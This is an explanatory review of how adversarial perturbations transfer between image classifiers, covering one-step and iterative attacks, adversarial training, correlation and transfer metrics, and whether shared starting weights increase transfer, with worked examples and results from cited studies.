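# Transfer of iterative adversarial perturbations between neural networks, and the effect of shared starting weights

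## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and random starting weights

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, chosen so that a neural network misclassifies it. A perturbation computed on one network often fools a second network, even one the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, and it depends on how similar the two networks' weaknesses are. Those weaknesses might be more similar if the networks began training from the same weights. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported a high correlation between the perturbations computed on such networks.

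### Loss, input gradient and budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, each from 0 to 255, and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR10 collection, has 3,072 values. A neural network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function.

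Training sets the weights by feeding in small batches of labelled images, measuring the error with a loss function, and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class: J(X, y) = −log p(y | X). The loss on an image is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

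An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Its sign gives the direction to move a pixel, and its size gives how fast the loss changes.

The attacker also stays within a perturbation budget ε, the most that any one pixel value may change. At ε = 16, a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* at or below ε = 16, because viewers see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

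Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter. If a network's response were just a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the unfavourable direction would shift the sum by ε·m·n. The budget ε stays the same as images get larger, but the shift grows with n, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the response.

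### One-step and iterative attacks

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard one-step attack. It computes one input gradient, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the whole budget:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(gradient of J at X)

If the loss were exactly linear around the image, no perturbation within the budget could do better. Real networks are only roughly linear there, so Kurakin and his co-authors proposed taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method:

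X(0) = X,  X(n+1) = Clip{ X(n) + α · sign(gradient of J at X(n)) }

Here α is the step size. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

A toy image with three pixels, (100, 150, 200), shows the difference. Suppose that changing the pixels by a, b and c raises the loss by 5a − 2b + 3c − 2ac. The input gradient is then (5 − 2c, −2, 3 − 2a). With ε = 2 and α = 1, three steps go as follows.

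| Step | Gradient before the step | Image before clipping | Image after clipping | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, −2, 3) | (101, 149, 201) | (101, 149, 201) | 8 |
| 2 | (3, −2, 1) | (102, 148, 202) | (102, 148, 202) | 12 |
| 3 | (1, −2, −1) | (103, 147, 201) | (102, 148, 201) | 13 |

FGSM would have moved straight to (102, 148, 202) and stopped there, with a rise of 12. At step 3 of the iterative attack, lowering the third pixel now does more harm than raising it, so the attack reverses that pixel's direction. Three more steps would take the pixel to 198 and the rise to 16.

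A second network whose loss lacks the −2ac term has the same gradient at the clean image, and therefore the same one-step perturbation. Its iterative perturbation is different because the third pixel stays at 202. An iterative attack depends on details of the particular network that one gradient at the clean image doesn't capture, so two networks must be more alike to have similar iterative perturbations than to have similar one-step perturbations.

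Kurakin and his co-authors set α = 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, and Na and colleagues adopted the same rule. At ε = 16, both expressions give 20 steps, four more than are needed to reach the edge of the budget when moving in a constant direction. The rule was a heuristic meant to allow enough steps to reach the edge while limiting the computation the experiments required.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that takes the same kind of signed steps as the basic iterative method but starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean image. The software library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) treats the basic iterative method as a special case of PGD, with a per-pixel limit and no random start.

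The least-likely-class attack targets the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Each step is meant to lower the loss for that class, using the same formula with a minus sign and the new label. The attack was introduced because ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has so many similar classes that an ordinary attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. It is also very effective against the network used to compute it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that one network's error rate at ε = 16 was 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and, to the nearest percent, 100% under the iterative least-likely-class attack.

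### Source, target and what the attacker can see

An attacker computes a perturbation on the source network and tries it on the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its gradients, and normally uses it as the source. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the target's weights or gradients, so they must either learn from the target's outputs or use another network as the source.

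*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who could only submit images to a remote classifier and read the labels it returned. The attacker used those labels to train a substitute network, computed perturbations on the substitute, and sent the perturbed images to the remote classifier. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them.

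Na and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any test in which the source and target are different networks. The same experimenters may have trained both, using the same data and code. This setting is easier for the attacker than MetaMind's. The difference matters when the networks share starting weights, because an outsider has no obvious way to obtain those weights.

### Adversarial training

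Adversarial training trains a network on both clean and perturbed images, with their correct labels. The perturbations have to be recomputed during training because the network's weaknesses change as its weights change.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes one-step adversarial training with batches of 32 images. The program replaces 16 images in each batch with one-step adversarial versions computed on the current network, then updates the weights on the mixed batch. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy against a one-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%. It barely helped against iterative attacks, with accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack at the same ε rising from 0.7% to 1.5%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative perturbations but saw no benefit.

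Mądry and colleagues did get one, on smaller images. They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights: the average over images of [ the maximum of J(X + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the budget ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting images handles the outer minimum. Training on CIFAR10 used seven PGD steps of size 2 at ε = 8. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps.

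The term "adversarially trained" therefore covers two quite different kinds of network. Na and colleagues compared starting weights using networks of the one-step kind, some with an extra term in the loss. These networks remained weak against iterative attacks.

### What is random in training

Two training runs with the same code and data normally produce different networks. The program draws the starting weights at random. It then shuffles the training images, usually again for each epoch (one pass through the data), and randomly crops or mirrors them (augmentation). Some networks are also trained with dropout, which switches off random units. The graphics processor adds further variation because its fastest routines do not always return exactly the same result.

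Networks trained from the same starting weights can differ from each other about as much as networks trained from different ones. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this on CIFAR10 by varying one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. Two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only irregularities in the processor's computations remained.

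Training magnifies even the smallest difference between two runs. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, and after three epochs the two runs had accuracies of 41% and 31%. Both ended near 90%, but over many runs this change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined.

Other results conflict on how much each of these sources matters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found that fixing the data order alone did not reduce disagreement between runs, but fixing both the data order and the starting weights did. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, lists more conflicting results. Jordan also reproduced the sensitivity to tiny changes, but found that it depends on how long training lasts. None of this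 work suggests that fixing one source also fixes the others.

These figures all concern predictions on clean images, and two networks could disagree on a tenth of those images and still have similar input gradients. But the figures do show that "the same initialization" is an incomplete description of an experiment, because it doesn't specify whether the data order and augmentation were also the same. "Different initialization" is incomplete in the same way. For example, Kurakin and colleagues compared two copies of one architecture that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

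Starting weights can also come from a pretrained model or from a checkpoint, a copy of a network saved partway through training. Na and colleagues first trained each CIFAR10 network for 10 epochs and used the result as the common starting point, so their networks shared some training as well as their initial random weights.

### How transfer came to light

Separately trained networks share some weak points, even though training involves so much chance that one would expect each network to have its own. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They split the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations that always fooled one network fooled the other in 6% to 8% of cases, against about 2% for random noise of the same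 strength. Enlarging the perturbations by about 40% raised the rate to 43% in one direction and 27% in the other, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that perturbations transfer because networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so respond to the same directions of change. They also trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST, each with a different random seed for its starting weights, dropout and batches. One-step perturbations aimed at a single network gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, close to the 91.1% from perturbations aimed at all twelve. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the finding of transfer to other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees. At least 49% of perturbations transferred between neural networks trained on separate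 parts of MNIST.

Transfer does not require shared starting weights, since Goodfellow's twelve networks all started from different weights. It is still an open question whether two networks share more adversarial perturbations, particularly iterative ones, if they start from the same weights.

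## Measuring correlation and measuring transfer

Two networks can share adversarial perturbations in two senses. The perturbations computed on each network for the same image may be similar, or a perturbation computed on one network may fool the other. Researchers measure similarity with correlations and fooling with error rates, and the two measures can give different results. Na and colleagues used correlation to study the effect of starting weights, so their results bear on transfer only to the extent that correlation predicts it.

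### Likeness of perturbations and of gradients

Perturbation correlation is the Pearson correlation between the perturbations a and b that two networks yield for one image:

ρ = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

The sums run over all pixel values, and ā and b̄ are the averages of the two perturbations. The result is 1 for identical perturbations, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Na and colleagues averaged the correlation over 128 randomly chosen CIFAR10 test images at each budget ε.

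Cosine similarity of input gradients compares the networks before any attack. With g for one network's gradient at the clean image and h for the other's, it is

cos(g, h) = Σ gᵢhᵢ / ( √Σ gᵢ² · √Σ hᵢ² )

This measure needs just one gradient from each network, but it applies only to the clean image. It equals 1 for the two networks in the previous section's toy image example, but after six steps their iterative perturbations, (2, −2, −2) and (2, −2, 2), have a correlation of 0.5.

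The two measures also weight pixels differently. Cosine similarity gives most weight to pixels with large gradients. A signed attack discards gradient size, so in perturbation correlation a pixel that hardly affects either network counts as much as one that both depend on. Neither measure reflects how easily a network is fooled, because both divide out the overall size of what they compare.

### Three ways to count success

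Kurakin and colleagues started from 1,000 images and kept those that the source network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the target network also misclassified when perturbed. It measures the success of an attacker who tests each perturbation on the source and sends the target only those that worked. The rate doesn't count perturbations that failed on the source, so an attack that rarely fools the source can still have a high transfer rate.

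The unfiltered error rate is the share of all perturbed images that the target misclassifies, whether or not the source did. It describes an attacker who perturbs every image, and it includes mistakes the target would have made without the perturbation. For one attack between two copies of the same architecture, Kurakin and colleagues found a transfer rate of 13% and an unfiltered error rate of 32%, but a network with that architecture misclassifies about 22% of clean images. The black-box accuracies that Na and colleagues report are 100% minus the unfiltered error rate.

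A low rate of either kind may mean that the networks have different weaknesses, or only that the target is hard to fool. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations by dividing the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack. It counts only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly when clean, which excludes pre-existing mistakes. The table gives some of its results for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of different designs, attacked with PGD at ε = 4. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

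| Source | Target | Target's error, transferred attack | Target's error, white-box attack | Normalized transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 14.2% | 10% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-50 | 6.8% | 32.2% | 21% |
| ViT-B | Swin-B | 5.4% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Swin-B | ViT-B | 13.6% | 42.0% | 32% |

Transfer depends on direction, as the table shows. Perturbations transferred from ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50 almost five times as often as in the other direction, and normalizing reduces that gap to a factor of two. Correlation and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, so neither alone can explain the difference.

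Normalized transfer has its own weakness because it depends on the white-box attack in the denominator. Wang and colleagues also tried OPS, an attack designed for transfer. From Swin-B to ViT-B, it fooled the target on 13.8% of images, almost the same as PGD. But OPS is a weaker white-box attack and fooled ViT-B on only 17.4% of images when computed on ViT-B itself, so normalized transfer is 79% for OPS and 32% for PGD. The ratio is also unstable when the target is nearly impossible to fool, and undefined when the white-box attack never succeeds.

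### From correlation to a rise in loss

The target's loss connects likeness with success. Let δ be the source's perturbation and g the target's gradient at the clean image. If the target's loss is roughly linear within the budget, then

J(X + δ) ≈ J(X) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, build their analysis on this approximation. A one-step white-box attack sets δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which makes every term positive and raises the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|. A perturbation from another network that also moves each pixel by +ε or −ε gains ε|gᵢ| wherever its direction matches the target's, and loses the same amount wherever it doesn't:

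rise = ε · ( Σ|gᵢ| over agreeing pixels − Σ|gᵢ| over disagreeing pixels )

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) uses the same decomposition for an attacker who has to guess the signs of the target's gradient.

Suppose now that disagreement is unrelated to gradient size, so that |gᵢ| has the same average in both groups. If a fraction p of pixels agree, the rise is (2p − 1) times the white-box rise. The correlation takes the same value. When each perturbation raises about as many pixels as it lowers, both averages are near zero, every agreeing pixel adds to the correlation and every disagreeing pixel subtracts the same amount, so

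ρ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,  or  p = (1 + ρ)/2

The transferred perturbation therefore raises the target's loss by about ρ times as much as the target's own perturbation would.

At ρ = 0.3, two perturbations of a CIFAR10 image agree on about 1,997 of its 3,072 pixel values (65%) and disagree on the other 1,075. The changes at those 1,075 values move the target's loss in the wrong direction, and the attack keeps 30% of its white-box effect.

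Whether 30% is enough depends on how much the white-box attack has to spare. If the full white-box rise is k times what it takes to make the target misclassify the image, the transferred perturbation succeeds when ρ is above 1/k. With k = 4, any correlation above 0.25 will do. (Strictly, misclassification happens when another class overtakes the true one, which is not a fixed level of loss. The same argument works with the true class's lead in place of the loss.)

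### Why transfer grows with the budget

Under the linear approximation, k is proportional to ε, so transfer requires less correlation when the budget is larger. For a CIFAR10 image on which a white-box attack barely succeeds at ε = 4, the required correlation changes as follows.

| ε | k | Correlation needed | Pixel values that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3,072 (100%) |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2,304 (75%) |
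| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 1,920 (62.5%) |
| 32 | 8 | 0.125 | 1,728 (56.25%) |

Transfer can increase with ε even if the perturbations become no more alike. Images differ in how much they must change before a network misclassifies them, so at the same correlation, the target misclassifies more of them as ε increases. The source network may already misclassify nearly all of them. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. Comparing transfer rates between two pairs of networks is therefore informative only at the same ε, and preferably at several values.

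### How far the approximation holds

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this reasoning quite directly in *Prior Convictions*. They computed one-step perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign at a randomly chosen 20% of pixel values, and set the rest to +ε or −ε at random. About half of the random signs are correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs are correct and ρ is about 0.2. At a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 on the 0–255 scale), the classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the images. It may also misclassify some of these images without any perturbation.

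Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment using only images the network had classified correctly, and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR10. In one version, they kept the correct signs at the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients. This fooled all three networks on about 70% of images, although the correlation was only about 0.3.

That version breaks the assumption that disagreement is unrelated to gradient size, in a way that favours the attacker. Two real networks probably do the same, since a tiny gradient at a pixel can easily have opposite signs in the two networks. Suppose half of the pixels have gradients three times as large as the other half, and the perturbations agree on 80% of the pixels with large gradients and 50% of the rest. Overall agreement is 65% and ρ is 0.3, but the loss rises by 45% of the white-box amount. If the perturbations disagreed more often where gradients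 were large, the rise would be smaller than ρ implies. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that gradient sizes were fairly concentrated on all three datasets, which limits the error in both directions.

The formula is even less accurate for iterative attacks, because some pixels change by less than the budget allows and the target's gradient differs between the clean image and the perturbed one.

A small correlation can also arise by chance. If the values are independent, two unrelated patterns of +ε and −ε over 3,072 values have a correlation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so 0.3 is more than 16 standard deviations from chance. But neighbouring pixels are not independent. Ilyas and colleagues replaced each square tile of a gradient with its average and found that the result still pointed in a similar direction to the original. If signs came in blocks of 2 by 2 pixels,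 an image would have only 768 independent values and the standard deviation would be 0.036. With blocks of 4 by 4, it would be 0.072. A correlation of 0.05 on a single image is therefore very little evidence that two patterns are related, although averaging over 128 images, as Na and colleagues did, reduces the chance variation by a factor of about 11.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

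Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer. One describes the target network, one describes the source network, and one describes the pair.

The size of the target's input gradient is S = ‖g‖, where the choice of norm depends on the perturbation budget. For a limit on each pixel, S is Σ|gᵢ|, the sum in the white-box rise above. A target with a large S is easy to fool with perturbations from any source network.

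Gradient alignment, R, is the cosine similarity between the source's and target's gradients. When the budget limits the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length, the transferred rise divided by the white-box rise is exactly R. When the budget limits each pixel, the share of pixels where the gradients agree in sign, weighted by gradient size, determines this ratio.

The variability of the source's loss surface is a variance:

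V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the source's loss at the attacked image, and E is the average over versions of the source trained on different samples of data. If the loss surface varies a lot between versions, an attack may reach a peak that exists only in the version the attacker trained. The same formula would work for versions that differ in their random starting weights instead of their training samples, though Demontis and colleagues did not try this.

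Their main image experiment used handwritten eights and nines. Source and target models had separate training sets of 5,900 images each. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. For each type, they trained a strongly regularized version, whose training penalized complexity heavily, and a weakly regularized one.

The strongly regularized version always had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool in a white-box attack. It was also the better source, and its loss surface varied less. Sources trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. However, gradient size could not be used to compare different types of model. The weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool.

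Across pairs of models, R correlated significantly with both perturbation correlation and the ratio of black-box to white-box error. This is the best direct evidence for using perturbation correlation as a sign of transfer. It comes from two-class problems and small models, though a second experiment, on detecting Android malware, gave similar results.

Pairs of models with well-aligned gradients may resemble each other in other ways, so these correlations don't establish that alignment causes transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an experiment that deliberately varied alignment. It trained 16 pairs of LeNet networks, a small early design, on MNIST, eight pairs to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median success rate of transferred attacks was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the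 perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes a similar effect on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, where training networks to have less aligned gradients reduced transfer between them.

### Alignment without transfer

A perturbation has a correlation of 1 with itself, but it can still fail to fool the network it was computed on. In Wang and colleagues' results, PGD perturbations computed on the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B fooled that network on only 14.2% of images. For most images, k was below 1, so even a correlation of 1 was not enough.

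Perturbations rarely transfer between different adversarially trained networks, even though their gradient maps show positive similarity. Wang and colleagues labeled each pixel value positive, negative or insensitive according to the target's gradient, then compared the resulting maps by cosine similarity. They preferred these maps to raw gradients because adversarial training leaves many gradients close to zero. Similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks and near zero between standard ones. Yet at ε = 4, perturbations transferred between different adversarially trained networks only 5.8% of the time on average. This is 3 percentage points above the 2.8% rate from a standard ResNet-50 to three other standard networks.

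For adversarially trained networks, normalized transfer is between 10% and 32% for all twelve ordered pairs, which suggests that they have more weaknesses in common than raw transfer rates would indicate. The difference between the two measures matters for Na and colleagues' comparison of starting weights, which also used adversarially trained networks. High correlation between such networks shows that their perturbations point in similar directions, but the perturbations may still be too weak to fool either network.

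### Transfer without alignment

Transfer without correlation is harder to explain. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted perturbations transferred between different ImageNet networks even though the networks' gradients were almost orthogonal, with cosine similarities close to 0.

Part of the explanation may be that a cosine similarity "close to 0" can still be large enough for transfer. Inception v3, a common ImageNet network, takes 268,203 input values, so the cosine similarity between two vectors of independent values that size has a standard deviation of only about 0.002. A cosine similarity of 0.03 would be 15 times that, and would be enough for transfer wherever k is above about 33. Values of k that large are at least conceivable, because the effect of a fixed ε grows with the number of pixels. Gradients at the clean image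 may also be a poor guide to what happens further away.

Wang and colleagues propose that much of the transfer in the literature is due to the size of the perturbations. Studies often use ε = 16, which may damage the image enough to confuse any network, even one that shares no weakness with the source. At that budget, PGD perturbations computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average, even though the sensitivity maps of standard and adversarially trained networks have almost no similarity. OPS perturbations computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard networks 71.9% of the time at ε = 16 but only 14.3% at ε = 4.

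The first-order argument also predicts that drop, since a quarter of the budget requires four times the correlation, so the drop doesn't show whether the errors at ε = 16 came from general damage to the image. Wang and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target network gives one particular wrong answer, and general damage is unlikely to produce that answer. OPS succeeded 11.7% of the time at ε = 16 and ordinary PGD never did, but steering a second network to a chosen class is harder than causing any error, even when the two networks share weaknesses. A more direct control would be random noise of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, or perturbations computed for other images. Noise has no correlation with the target's gradient, so any errors it causes must come from damage to the image. Without such a control, a high untargeted transfer rate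 at ε = 16 is weak evidence that two networks are alike.

### Similarity of internal representations

Networks can also resemble each other in how they process clean images. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures this by running the same images through two networks and recording the activations (outputs) of one layer in each. It then tabulates how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of images and compares the two tables. The score is 1 if the same pairs of images have similar activations in both layers and 0 if the tables are unrelated.

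Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CKA predicts transfer between 20 image classifiers under 14 attacks. The CKA scores averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Four kinds of correlation coefficient showed no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer for any attack.

A decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits, appeared to do better. Its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate in 96% of test cases for targeted black-box attacks and 91% for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that works. But success rates for these two groups were almost all close to 93%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so there was little variation to predict. For white-box attacks taken together,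 only about 3% of predictions were within one point. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network, so it could have learned how vulnerable each one usually is without using similarity.

The study is not a strong test, because similarity and most success rates varied little. It is also puzzling that most attacks succeeded more often after transfer (over 90%) than on the networks they were computed on (87% on average). Still, Klause and Bunzel found, like Demontis and colleagues, that transfer depends on which network is the source and which is the target. AlexNet, a small early network, was the best source for 8 of the 14 attacks, and the large RegNet_X_32GF was the easiest target for all 14. CKA could not have predicted this dependence, because it gives a pair of networks the same value in both directions.

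A simple example also shows why CKA and gradient similarity may differ. Suppose one linear network has weights w and another has weights w + v, where v is perpendicular to every clean image. Their outputs on clean images are identical, so their CKA is 1. But their input gradients differ by v, which can be arbitrarily large, and an attacker can move the image in that direction.

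## Transfer between networks with different starting weights

Perturbations transfer even between networks that began from different random weights, so shared starting weights could only add to existing transfer. The amount of transfer between such networks varies widely with the number of attack steps, the training method, the dataset and the two architectures.

### One step or many

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. They trained both from scratch on ImageNet, then perturbed 1,000 test images at ε = 16. The ranges in the table cover transfer in both directions.

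| Attack | Source's own error | Transfer rate | Target's unfiltered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (FGSM) | 65–66% | 56–58% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78–79% | 41–46% | 50–51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 99–100% | 13–15% | 32–35% |

The one-step attack has a higher transfer rate than the basic iterative attack, but their unfiltered error is almost equal. The two measures differ because the transfer rate's denominator is the number of images that fool the source network.

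Inception v3, the source network in one direction, misclassifies about 22% of clean images. If it still misclassifies those after the attack, the one-step attack newly fools it on roughly 65 − 22 = 43% of images, and the basic iterative attack on 78 − 22 = 56%. Multiplying by the transfer rates of 56% and 46% gives the share of all images on which each attack fools both networks, which is about 24% for the one-step attack and 26% for the iterative attack. In the other direction, the shares are 26% and 23%, respectively. The iterative attack therefore fools both networks about as often as the one-step attack, but it also fools the source on many extra images, and any network is probably hard to fool on those.

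By the same calculation, the least-likely-class attack fools both networks on only 10% to 12% of images, so the denominator doesn't explain why it transfers poorly.

It also doesn't explain Kurakin and colleagues' top-5 results, which count a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. On that measure, the target's unfiltered error was 28% to 29% under the one-step attack and only 17% to 19% under the basic iterative attack, even though the iterative attack caused far more error on the source (76% against 46%). Iteration pushed the true class well down the source's ranking, but mostly moved it down only a few places in the target's.

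Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, but they did not test this. The top-5 results and the toy example in the first section both fit the idea. In the toy example, the later steps responded to a term in the source network's loss that was absent from the second network's loss. Two features of the experiment make the evidence weaker than it appears.

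First, the iterative attack changes some pixels by less than the limit, so one-step images are changed more in total, and some of the target's errors on them may come from general damage to the image. Second, the least-likely-class attack differs from FGSM in its goal as well as its number of steps. Making one class more probable on the source network may not necessarily make the true class much less probable on another network. The transfer tables have no one-step version of this attack, so the drop to 13% can't be attributed to the extra steps alone.

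The experiment also included an Inception v3 with a different nonlinear function (ELU instead of ReLU) and the newer Inception v4. From the same source, one-step perturbations transferred at 56% to the other copy, 58% to the ELU network and 47% to Inception v4. For the basic iterative attack, the rates were 46%, 45% and 33%. Perturbations therefore transferred about as often to the ELU network as to the copy that differed only in its random starting weights. Each rate is based on roughly 430 to 780 images, so differences of two or three percentage points can arise by chance.

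### Networks with the same training method

Na and colleagues found that iteration had the opposite effect. They trained 20-layer ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, on CIFAR10. Some had standard training and others had one-step adversarial training, in which 64 of the 128 images in each batch carried a one-step least-likely-class perturbation of random size up to ε = 16. The source and target networks started from different weights. The table gives the target's accuracy at ε = 16, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

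| Source | Target | One-step attack | Basic iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 82.7% | 28.5% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 31.6% | 60.1% |

Swapping the sources and targets gave similar results. For the iterative attack, the four accuracies were then 4.1%, 25.3%, 61.2% and 54.8%.

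Different starting weights barely protect a standard network from perturbations computed on another standard network. A white-box attack on the same target leaves an accuracy of 12.2% with one step and 0% with many, and computing the perturbation on the other network instead raises that accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. If iterative perturbations generally overfitted to one network's weights, the increase should have been much larger.

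The previous section's condition for transfer, that the perturbation correlation ρ must be above 1/k, may explain why these results differ from the ImageNet ones. Extra steps raise k, because they find a better attack on the source's kind of network, and they probably lower ρ. On ImageNet these changes may have roughly cancelled out. On CIFAR10, with small images, ten classes and the same ε, k may have risen more than ρ fell. Neither group reported the numbers needed to check this, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the iterative perturbations were less alike than the one-step ones.

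Iteration matters even more between adversarially trained networks. Replacing a one-step attack with an iterative one lowers the target's accuracy from 82.7% to 28.5%. Na and colleagues attribute the one-step attack's weakness to a change in the source's gradient at the clean image. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attack at exactly the point that a step along this gradient reaches, so the gradient comes to point in a direction that is harmful only over a short distance.

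They checked this by comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a perturbed image, averaged over 128 test images. In adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two fell faster along the gradient's direction than along a random direction. For perturbations with ε between about 1 and 3, it was slightly negative, so going further in the original direction would have reduced the loss. An iterative attack avoids this by recomputing the gradient and changing direction. The high accuracy of 82.7% therefore reflects a weak perturbation and doesn't show that the two networks have different vulnerabilities. One-step perturbations from the adversarially trained source were also weaker against the standard target, leaving 31.6% accuracy, compared with 16.2% for those from the standard source.

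Iteration weakened the attack only in the last row of the table. Perturbations from the adversarially trained source left the standard target with 31.6% accuracy after one step and 60.1% after many. The later steps must have exploited something that a second adversarially trained network largely shares but the standard network lacks, which is a form of overfitting to the training method rather than to one network's weights.

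Na and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. They also found that iterative perturbations from two adversarially trained networks were more correlated than those from networks of different kinds, and proposed that the training method shapes the loss surface. Their evidence comes from very few networks of each kind, and the advantage of a source with the same training did not hold for their 110-layer networks. The result still weakens Kurakin and colleagues' hope that the poor transfer of iterative attacks would indirectly give adversarially trained networks some protection.

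### Robust networks with different architectures

A white-box iterative attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in that comparison to 0%. The four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that Wang and colleagues studied are much more robust, and their sensitivity maps were similar even though their architectures ranged from convolutional networks to transformers.

Training method mattered more than architecture for these networks. Wang and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at ε = 4. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled it on 0.4% of images, while those from the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, whose architectures are quite different from its own, fooled it on 6.8%, 7.4% and 7.0%. The target was the same each time, so its robustness doesn't explain the difference. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better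 than PGD from the standard ResNet-50, with success rates of 0.6% to 2.2%.

Some of the gap may arise because the source's perturbations transfer better in general, rather than because the networks are more alike. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, while those made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks on 1.4% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained network is sensitive mainly in compact regions around the object, which other networks also rely on, while a standard network is sensitive in scattered places that an adversarially trained one does not use. On this account, an attacker can exploit less of the image in an adversarially trained network, and perturbations transfer more easily from it to a standard network than the other way.

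The same tendency held at the larger budget, ε = 16. PGD perturbations transferred between the adversarially trained classifiers 37.2% of the time on average, but only 6.2% of the time from the standard ResNet-50 to other standard networks.

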